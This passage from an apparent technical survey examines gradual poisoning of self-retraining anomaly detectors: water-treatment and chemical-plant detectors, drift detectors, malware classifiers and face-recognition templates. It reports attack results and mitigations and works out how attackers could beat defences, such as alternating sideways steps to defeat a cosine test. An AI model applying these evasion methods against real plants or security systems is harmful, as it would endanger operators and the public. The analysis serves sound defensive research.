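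The detector retrains on new data and the most recent part of its old training data, leaving out anything it flagged. In the experiments, the new data were poisoned samples, each a sequence long enough to cover the signal's normal cycle. An attack counted as successful only if the retrained detector accepted the planned false readings and still raised no alarms on normal data. A successful attack would therefore not have triggered a false-alarm switch.

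Kravchik and colleagues used two methods to design the poisoned data. One moves the signal from normal towards the target, taking smaller steps whenever a step would raise an alarm. The other uses the network's learning process to estimate which small changes would most reduce the error on the target.

### From resilience to successful poisoning

The 2020 preprint *Can't Boil This Frog* used recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that a Singapore university built for security research. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten attacks that falsified sensor readings, and could not get the detector to accept any of them at full strength.

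Kravchik and Shabtai then scaled the false readings down. Four of the ten weakened attacks got past the detector, one of them without any poisoning. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the three that needed poisoning, and halving the threshold to 0.1 stopped the other. They concluded that detectors of physical processes are much harder to manipulate than image classifiers.

A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported the opposite result for seven of the same attacks, though the two studies differed in several ways.

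The most important difference was probably the attack data. The 2020 experiments used the false readings in the recording, many of which were extreme. In one attack, a tank sensor reported 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1. The recording also didn't include the true readings during the attacks, so Kravchik and Shabtai had no normal signal to start the poison from. In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues instead applied the same kinds of manipulation to normal training data, so they knew the true readings. The false readings differed from the true ones by 0.83 to 1 times the sensor's normal range.

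They also left out three attacks on pressure and flow sensors, keeping only those on tank levels, and trained the network until its average error was ten times smaller. They did not test which change caused the different results. The change in attack data can't fully explain them, because results on artificial signals changed too. In the 2020 tests, neither method could hide a significant attack that went beyond the signal's normal maximum, but in the later tests both could.

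Modelling extra signals did not reliably protect the detector. In 2020, two of the attacks failed against a network that modelled four particular signals, but later versions of both succeeded against a network that modelled the same four.

### Artificial waves and real water tanks

The artificial signals were smooth, repeating waves with random noise. Each poisoned sample lasted two periods of the wave, and the original training set was as long as ten poisoned samples. When the false reading stayed within the signal's normal range, the method based on the network's learning process hid changes of up to 90% of that range. This required 12 to 85 poisoned samples for networks with inputs of 12 to 42 time steps. If the wave repeated daily, 85 samples would take 170 days.

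Attacks that went above the normal maximum reached at most 0.5 because the network's last layer cannot output a value above 1. Poisoning cannot change this limit, so the detector stays protected against extreme false readings however long the attack lasts. Legitimate drift beyond the limit would also raise alarms, though Kravchik and colleagues think the limit leaves enough room for normal drift.

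They stopped each search for poison after 300 iterations, so a failure in their results means only that the search did not succeed within that limit. They found that, with unlimited time, an attacker could make the detector accept any target that its last layer could output. They consider unlimited attacks impractical, because normal drift would make the poison ineffective and a human operator might notice. Computing time is a minor obstacle, since even the slowest searches would have finished in about seven hours, but feeding hundreds of poisoned samples to a working plant would take far longer.

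On SWaT, the step-by-step method needed the following average numbers of poisoned samples. The sequence length is the number of time steps the network reads at once.

| Attack on the reported water level | Threshold | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: rises slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7: jumps up | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 16: falls slowly | 0.1 | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
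| 31: jumps down | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| 32: jumps up | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 33: jumps up | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 36: jumps down | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

At the usual threshold of 0.2, the two slow attacks needed only one or two samples at every length, because their reconstruction errors were already low. As with a centroid detector, targets close to the boundary take few samples to reach. The other method did no better overall on SWaT and never succeeded with attack 31.

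Kravchik and colleagues added two more water-distribution datasets in 2022. The step-by-step method needed at most eight samples on either dataset and failed only once, at a sequence length of 30.

### A chemical plant that reacts to the poison

Because recorded data cannot show how a plant would respond to an attack, Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 controls, and it shuts down if a pressure, level or temperature leaves its safe range.

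The attacks aimed to cause a shutdown by falsifying a single sensor. In one attack, the sensor falsely reports that too much liquid is leaving a vessel, so the controller closes the valve and liquid builds up behind it. When the false reports stop, the valve opens, and the rush of liquid trips a safety limit in the next vessel.

Each poisoned sample disturbs the plant in a similar way. The controllers react, other signals change, and those changes may raise an alarm or shut the plant down too early. Kravchik and colleagues trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict whether the plant would shut down. They also gave the plant time to recover between samples.

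| Attack | Alarms without poisoning | Alarms after poisoning | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

All four attacks succeeded. The 71 remaining alarms in attack 2 came just before the shutdown, after the false readings had ended, so they gave no useful warning.

An attacker would find this harder on a real plant. Kravchik and colleagues developed the attacks and trained both prediction models by running the simulator many times, and a real attacker would need an equally accurate model of the target plant. The detector also monitored only three or four of the 53 signals, and one that monitored more might have detected the controllers reacting.

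### Does keeping old data help?

Kravchik and colleagues tried one alternative to retraining on the new data and the latest part of the old, which was to draw a fixed number of samples at random from both. The attacker then needed more poisoned samples, but the overall findings did not change. The paper gives no figures for this test.

*Can't Boil This Frog* reports the same test with the same outcome, although it found overall that the detector resisted poisoning. In both studies, the choice of old data affected how much effort the attacker needed but not whether the attack worked. This agrees with the centroid results, where keeping honest data dilutes the poison and slows the attack.

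In the 2020 tests on artificial signals, the amount of poison an attacker needed also grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. For SWaT, Kravchik and Shabtai saved time by retraining on a set only ten times as long as the attack, although the full recording has nearly a million entries. If the amount keeps growing in proportion for larger sets, retraining on 100 times as much data would force an attacker to send about 100 times as much poison.

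None of these experiments properly tests a sliding window, because each retraining in the published procedure includes the retained clean data and all the poison accepted so far, and neither expires during the attack. It is also unclear how well a window would undo the effects of an attack on a neural network. A point stops affecting a centroid detector's mean once it leaves the training set, but a network that continues training from its existing weights may keep some of what it learned from discarded data.

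### Three mitigations and their costs

Kravchik and colleagues examined three ways to make poisoning harder. The first is to lower the alarm threshold, which works much like shrinking the radius of a centroid detector. In tests with attack 7, lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more samples, and below a certain level no attack succeeded within the limit. Too low a threshold causes false alarms, but the researchers could lower it to 0.05 without causing any on the whole SWaT recording. But the recording covers only 11 days, and a plant whose behaviour changes with the seasons might need a higher threshold.

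The second is to have the network read longer sequences. On SWaT, the attacker usually needed more samples as the sequences got longer. Longer sequences also lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks that the detector catches (1 is perfect). It fell from 0.846 for a single time step to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40 steps. The score doesn't show how much of the drop came from false alarms and how much from missed attacks.

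Longer sequences did not always make attacks harder. On recorded signals from the Tennessee Eastman process, the step-by-step method needed one to three samples at a length of 2 and usually only one at 12 or 22. Attacks became clearly harder only at lengths of 32 and above. An operator would therefore have to test several lengths on the plant's own data.

The third is to run two networks side by side, one reading short sequences and one reading long ones, and to raise an alarm if either detects an anomaly. The attacker then has to poison both. On artificial signals, the step-by-step method needed these numbers of samples:

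| Detector | Attack of size 0.4 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length 2 alone | 5 | 8 |
| Length 22 alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

Against the larger attack, the pair required almost eight times as many samples as the better of the two networks alone, but this result comes from a single pair of networks on artificial data. Kravchik and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the pair. Since either network can raise an alarm, the pair produces at least as many false alarms as the worse network alone, and no more than the two networks' false alarms combined. If each wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal sequences, the pair would flag between 0.1% and 0.2%.

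Keeping the network's design secret may also give an operator some protection. Kravchik and colleagues tested poison designed for an autoencoder on a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signals. The attack failed in all 70 settings they tried. However, the poison reduced the error on the target by about as much as it had for the autoencoder, so a longer attack might have worked.

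### Contaminated archives

Poisoned data can also get into the stored records an operator uses to build a detector. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published in August 2026, tested 11 kinds of detector on SWaT after adding contaminated data equal to 1 to 10% of the clean training data. The contaminated data were either randomly chosen attack readings, the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, or normal readings with added noise.

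| Detector | F1 score with clean training data | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with memory (LSTM) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The LSTM autoencoder, which reads 30 time steps in order, was the most accurate detector on clean data, but adding random attack readings equal to 1% of the training data halved its score. The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually and did worst at 10%. Noise had little effect on any detector at the one strength tested.

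Each detector was trained once, on unfiltered data. Under the self-admission rule, an earlier version of the detector would have flagged many of these attack readings and kept them out. The study therefore shows how much harm attack readings can do once they are in the training data, but not whether an attacker could gradually get them there over repeated retraining. It is most relevant to operators who rebuild their detectors from archives that may contain mislabelled attacks.

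The results may also exaggerate the harm. The added readings could come from the same attacks as the test readings, sometimes only seconds apart, so the detectors were trained on almost exactly what they later had to detect.

On the other hand, nobody designed the contamination for a particular detector. It hardly affected PCA, yet Rubinstein and colleagues had made a PCA detector miss most floods with traffic designed to turn its learned directions. A detector that copes with accidental contamination may still be easy to manipulate deliberately. The thresholds also came from clean, labelled data, which a plant that retrains on its own sensor readings may not have.

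### Physical rules as a fixed reference

Unlike web requests, a plant's readings must obey physical laws. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses such laws to filter training data. Several plants jointly train an autoencoder without sharing their data, and a plant may contribute to a training round only if its data pass the filter.

The filter learns two kinds of rule from clean recordings. One links pumps and valves to flow meters, because a running pump should move a certain amount of water and a stopped pump none. The other is a balance for each tank:

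change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the tank

Meters are imperfect, so each rule has a tolerance of 1.5 times the error that 99.9% of normal readings stay below. The filter rejects a batch of data if more than 1% of its rows break a rule. Retraining the detector does not change the rules, so poison cannot gradually loosen them.

In tests on three sets of water data, the filter rejected none of the 25 honest batches. In the worst batch, 0.51% of rows broke a rule, and lowering the limit from 1% to 0.5% caused false rejections. With five rules, the filter could recognise 12 of 35 SWaT attacks. With nine rules it recognised 20, but Nijsse and colleagues introduced the settings that produced the nine after the five had missed a ten-hour attack. Both figures depend on what the plant measures. On a distribution network without meters on its customers' supply, the filter recognised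 only 3 of 14 attacks, and on a boiler and steam turbine it was useless.

Attackers who knew the filter's nine rules could adjust their data to satisfy them. In tests where three of ten plants were malicious, the filter admitted only 3 of 60 batches containing replayed attacks, but 38 of 60 after the attackers adjusted them. The adjustments weakened the poison and sometimes produced absurd readings, such as a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour. When the server simply averaged the plants' contributions, the original poison lowered detection of the targeted attacks by 11.7 percentage points. The filter prevented 82% of that damage even when the attackers adjusted their data.

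These tests did not include gradual poisoning, which could get past the tank rule. The rule compares the change in level between two readings five seconds apart with the measured flows, but does not check the level itself. The filter detects attack 16, in which the reported level falls by a millimetre a second while the tank is filling. A much slower false drift could stay within the tolerance at every step and still take the reported level far from the true one. Zage and Nita-Rotaru's filters for network coordinates failed against small steps for the same reason. Checking the balance over several hours would catch slower drift, but small errors in the flow meters also add up over that time, so the operator would have to allow a wider tolerance.

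## Can a defender tell steered change from natural change?

Operators let old data expire so that a detector can follow drift. If steered change looked different from natural change, they could block it and still let the detector follow natural change. Researchers have looked for a difference in how much the data change and in whether successive updates keep moving in the same direction.

### How drift detectors work

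Drift detectors are programs that raise an alarm when a stream of data has changed. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe two main types. One monitors a model's errors, so it needs labels that give the correct answers. The other compares the distribution of recent data with that of earlier data, so it needs no labels, but it is more prone to false alarms.

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) belongs to the first type. It tracks *p*, the average number of points between one error and the next, and σ, the standard deviation of those gaps. When a model gets worse, its errors come closer together. EDDM divides *p* + 2σ by the highest value that sum has reached so far. If the ratio falls below 0.95, the system starts storing incoming points. If it falls below 0.90, EDDM raises an alarm and the system trains a new model on recent data, including the stored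 points. Suppose *p* was 50 and σ was 20 when the model was at its best, so the highest sum was 90. If *p* drops to 40 and σ stays the same, the ratio is 80/90, or 0.89, and the system retrains.

Gradual poisoning is a hard case for both types. A well-aimed attack may hardly affect errors on normal data, as Kloft and Laskov's simulations showed. Comparing distributions works only if the comparison goes back far enough. If an attacker moves a detector's centre 0.02 radii a day, successive days look almost identical, while days ten apart differ by 0.2 radii. But natural drift also adds up over ten days. A boiling-frog attack has the same form as incremental drift, a natural kind that Khan and Sadaoui describe as passing through intermediate stages that may each be too small to be statistically significant.

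### Alarms that help the attacker

An attacker can exploit an alarm that triggers retraining. Suppose a centroid detector has accumulated 100,000 points under the never-discard rule, but starts again from the last 1,000 accepted points whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. Without an alarm, 180 attack points on the boundary would move its centre by less than 0.002 radii. If they are among the last 1,000 points when the alarm is raised, the new centre is 0.18 radii from the old one. That shift is just enough for the detector to accept the farthest of Kloft and Laskov's 20 web exploits. The attacker can cause the alarm or wait for a genuine one.

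Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that an attacker who sends contradictory data during a real change can slow the model's adaptation to it. They also note that if experts label only the most informative points, poison that looks like the start of a new pattern uses up their time, even when they recognise it as poison.

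An alarm also says little about its cause. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned five classifiers that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected devices. One attack gave randomly chosen training records the wrong label. The other kept the labels and changed each feature by up to 10% of its range. EDDM raised more alarms than the two other drift detectors in the study, with these results for three of the classifiers:

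| Classifier | Attack | Alarms with no poison | With 40% of records altered | With all records altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | wrong labels | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Leveraging Bagging | wrong labels | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Leveraging Bagging | noise | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Streaming Random Patches | wrong labels | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Streaming Random Patches | noise | 13 | 1 | 0 |

No alarm in the wrong-label tests coincided with an altered record. In the noise test that produced 24 alarms, one of them did. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that a drift alarm does not prove poisoning.

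Poisoning could have caused the alarms even though they did not overlap with altered records. When all training records are altered, any alarm during training must coincide with an altered record, so the alarms probably came from a separate set of test records. The number of alarms is more informative, and it did not rise consistently with the amount of poison. Even without poison, Streaming Random Patches produced 2 alarms in one set of tests and 13 in the other.

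The Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, also seems to have learned very little. Its 94.2% accuracy and 88.8% precision on unpoisoned data exactly match those of a classifier that gives every record the most common label. If the tree did this, its errors, and therefore its alarms, would depend only on where the rarer records fell in the stream.

### Drift detectors for malware

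Security companies use drift detection to decide which programs their analysts should examine. They then add those programs, correctly labelled, to the training data, so looking unusual is the most direct way for a program to get into the next model's training set.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies an attacker who adds a trigger, a fixed set of changes to a program's features, to harmless programs. The attacker uploads these programs to a platform where security companies get samples, and an analyst correctly labels them harmless. The retrained classifier may then learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness and accept malware that carries it.

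To succeed, the malware must also get past the drift detector, because an analyst would recognise it if it is flagged. Yang and colleagues tested two detectors. CADE compresses each program with an autoencoder, then compares its distance from the centre of each class with the typical distance in that class. Transcendent measures how firmly a classifier places a program in its predicted class, relative to the training examples. The analysts examined the 500 most drifted samples from a month's 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data, and Yang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs.

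Against the classifier alone, most of the attack's success came from the trigger rather than the poisoning. A small trigger got 78% of Windows malware accepted without any poisoning, and 86% after the attacker added 1,000 poisoned programs. For Android, a small trigger succeeded 72% of the time without poisoning and 88% after the attacker added 4,000 poisoned apps. The attacker designed these triggers using an ordinary neural classifier. The largest triggers worked 99 to 100% of the time even without poisoning.

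With an autoencoder-based drift detector included, adding more poison sometimes made the whole attack less successful. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to separate the poisoned programs from one another to reconstruct them, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore moves programs with the trigger outwards, where they look more drifted. In one test on Windows programs, their average distance from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs grew from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance hardly changed, so an operator can't rely on this effect.

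The attacker's two needs conflict, because the harmless carriers must look drifted enough to enter the training set while the malware must not look drifted enough to reach an analyst. But neither detector separates hostile change from natural change. Both rank programs by how unusual they are and leave human analysts to judge them. Yang and colleagues tested only one round of retraining, in which every added program came from the attacker, so their results don't show what a slow campaign could achieve.

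### Treating brief changes as hostile

Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector meant to respond to real change and ignore poison. It assumes that real drift becomes increasingly common in the stream, while attacks come periodically and make up a small share of the data.

Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It processes points in batches of 25 to 100 and measures how badly it reproduces each batch. It fits a line to recent errors to find their trend, then tests whether the trend up to one batch helps to predict the trend at the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift. To try to keep poison from shaping the network, the detector also limits how much extreme examples can influence each update and uses a model of noise that lets the network switch off inputs that appear corrupted.

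Korycki and Krawczyk tested the new detector against five conventional drift detectors on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million points. In one series of tests they gave 5 to 25% of the points wrong labels, and in a second they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns, each made up of 250 similar points. In the second series, the most heavily attacked classifiers ended up worse than random guessing when paired with conventional detectors, while the classifier paired with the new detector stayed much more accurate. Korycki and Krawczyk also rank the detectors by a robustness score, but it is hard to interpret because its formula defines a loss, so lower should be better, yet they treat higher scores as better in the tables.

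The limit on extreme examples helped most against scattered wrong labels, and the noise model helped most against false patterns. In a stream of a million points, even 100 false patterns make up only 2.5% of the data, and each one is brief. Points that a gradual attacker sent steadily for weeks would look like real drift by Korycki and Krawczyk's criterion. They did not test such an attacker, or one who designed the poison to deceive the new detector.

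### Comparing one batch with the next

Hu and Duan's proof that some attacks defeat every choice of penalty uses a very simple example. Suppose the model is a single number, and each new task (a batch of training data) moves it part of the way to the value *z* that the batch suggests:

new value = *c* × old value + (1 − *c*) × *z*

Exponential forgetting is the same rule with *c* = 1 − 1/*n*. Now let the attacker shift every batch by the same amount Δ. If *e* is the model's average error, then

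new *e* − Δ = *c*(old *e* − Δ)

The gap between the error and Δ shrinks with each batch, so the model settles at the attacker's value. Setting *c* to 1 would keep the poison out, but the model would also keep its initial error. Hu and Duan let the defender choose a different *c* for every batch, but the defender still faces this dilemma.

Hu and Duan also propose a defence for attackers who poison only a few batches. A large update is ambiguous, because it may come from a poisoned batch or from a clean one that is repairing earlier damage. Their task-to-task verification combines the last two updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out. In the one-number example with constant *c*, write *u*ₜ for the latest update and *u*ₜ₋₁ for the one before. Then

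*u*ₜ − *cu*ₜ₋₁ = (1 − *c*)(*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁)

The score therefore measures how much two successive batches disagree, regardless of how corrupt the model already was. If the score is too high, the system discards both updates and restores the model it had before them.

Hu and Duan split each of two standard image collections into 100 batches of 500 images and poisoned 10 of the batches. They flagged a score if it was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five. The defence detected every attack on both collections. On the collection where they trained only the model's last layer, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. But the attacks were far from subtle. In the test with a partly trained model, they added 10 to every feature in each poisoned batch.

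A gradual attacker could avoid these jumps. If the attacker shifts every batch by the same amount, successive batches agree, and only the start of the attack stands out. If the shift grows a little each time, each disagreement is small. The attack can also raise the threshold. Suppose the last five scores were all 1, which sets the threshold at 2.5. A score of 2.4 passes and raises the next threshold to 3.2.

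Hu and Duan prove that, with *K* poisoned batches out of *T*, the model's final squared error is at most proportional to *K*²/*T*, so it approaches zero as clean batches accumulate. The proof assumes a linear model, an attacker who alters only labels, and a number of poisoned batches that stays fixed as *T* grows. It also assumes that the true relationship between inputs and labels is the same in every batch, so the guarantee doesn't cover the kind of drift that makes steered change hard to recognise.

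### The direction of successive updates

An attacker with one target has to keep pushing the same way. Ten steps of 0.1 radii in one direction move a centre by 1 radius, while ten steps of the same length in random directions partly cancel. On average, the squared distance from the start is then the sum of the squared steps, 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the centre typically ends up about √0.1, or 0.32 radii, away. After 100 steps, the steered centre has moved 10 radii and the randomly moving one typically about 1 radius. The steered sequence therefore looks suspicious even though none of its individual steps does.

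Lovisotto and colleagues used this idea to defend the kind of face recognition system they had attacked. In their attack, the attacker wears glasses with a coloured pattern designed by computer to make the attacker's face resemble the victim's. Each new pair disguises the attacker a little less, until the system accepts the attacker without glasses. Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack by digitally adding the glasses to photographs, for 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim.

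The template began with ten images of the victim and never discarded any. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary photographs. For one widely used network, FaceNet, the success rates were:

| How the system compares a new image | Weight of stored images | After 1 poisoned image | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the average of the template | equal | 1% | 9% | 77% |
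| with the average of the template | recent ones count more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| with the closest stored image | equal | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| with the closest stored image | recent ones count more | 86% | 97% | 97% |

Giving recent images more weight made the attack much faster, as expected from the arithmetic of the centroid detector. The system still recognised the victim almost as often as before, so a false-alarm switch would have helped little.

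The defence looks at the direction from the template's centre to each new image. For two successive images with directions *d*₁ and *d*₂, it calculates

cos θ = (*d*₁ · *d*₂) / (‖*d*₁‖ ‖*d*₂‖)

This value is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is too high, the system removes the images from the template. FaceNet describes a face with 512 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so a repeated direction should be easy to notice.

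Lovisotto and colleagues found that this test caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned image, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photographs. But legitimate changes can also go in one direction. If a man grows a beard, every new image of him falls on the same side of his template. An earlier defence by Biggio and colleagues would also reject him, because it restored the old template if a run of updates quickly moved the template's centre outside a fixed sphere.

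Lovisotto and colleagues measured how often the rule rejects legitimate updates by testing it on more than 1.1 million of them. They set the threshold so that the proportion of legitimate updates it rejected equalled the proportion of poisoned updates it missed. Across three networks, that proportion was 5 to 8% overall and 11 to 15% for people wearing glasses or sunglasses. A user whose template updates once a day would lose a legitimate update every two or three weeks, or about once a week with glasses.

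The 5 to 7% result for ageing offers limited reassurance, because the test grouped each person's photographs into three-year spans and shuffled the order within each span. It therefore didn't include a face that changes steadily in one direction, which is the natural change most like an attack.

### What it costs to hide the direction

Lovisotto and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. The simplest response would be to wait for the victim to log in normally between poisoned images. The test compares consecutive updates, so it would never compare two poisoned images with each other. Waiting would only slow the attack, unless the system also compares updates that are further apart.

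An attacker who supplies every update can disguise the steering by adding sideways movement. Against a centroid detector, for example, the attacker can place one point 45 degrees to the left of the target's direction and the next 45 degrees to the right. The two steps are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, and a test based on the cosine between successive steps is useless. The sideways movements cancel, and each step still makes 71% of the progress of a direct one, so the attacker needs only about 1.4 times as many points.

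A longer comparison is harder to beat. If the defender measures how far the centre has moved over *k* updates, the attacker can move it no further than random steps would, which is √*k* steps' worth instead of *k*. The attack then needs √*k* times as many points:

| Updates the defender compares | Forward part of each step | Attack points needed, relative to a direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1.4 times |
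| 10 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10% | 10 times |

These figures assume the attacker supplies all the data. When honest data arrive too, they provide some of the randomness, so the attacker has to add less. Once the centre reaches its ceiling, the updates no longer have any overall direction, so a test on updates has to detect the attack before then.

Moving more slowly does not by itself defeat a test based on the cosine, because the formula divides by the length of each step, so short steps in one direction score the same as long ones. Slowness does help against a test that measures total movement over a fixed period, but honest data limit how far a slow attacker can move the centre. Placing points only half a radius ahead of the centre halves that maximum distance. To reach the farthest of Kloft and Laskov's exploits, the attacker would then need 26.4% of the traffic instead of 15.2%.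 Sending full-length steps less often lowers the attacker's share of the traffic, and below 15.2% the attack should fail. If hardly any honest data arrive, as with a phone whose owner seldom unlocks it by face, moving slowly only makes the attack take longer.

Comparing over longer periods also makes natural drift easier to see. If a company's traffic grows every month, its detector's updates move steadily in one direction, and an attacker whose target lies in that direction can add to the movement without changing its pattern. The operator then needs evidence from outside the data stream. Lovisotto and colleagues cite Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, which required users to enter a PIN or password before it would update their face template. The operator of a web server can't ask visitors for a PIN, but can check whether a shift in traffic began with a software release. An attacker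 who can only send requests can't alter the release log, though they can time an attack to coincide with a release.
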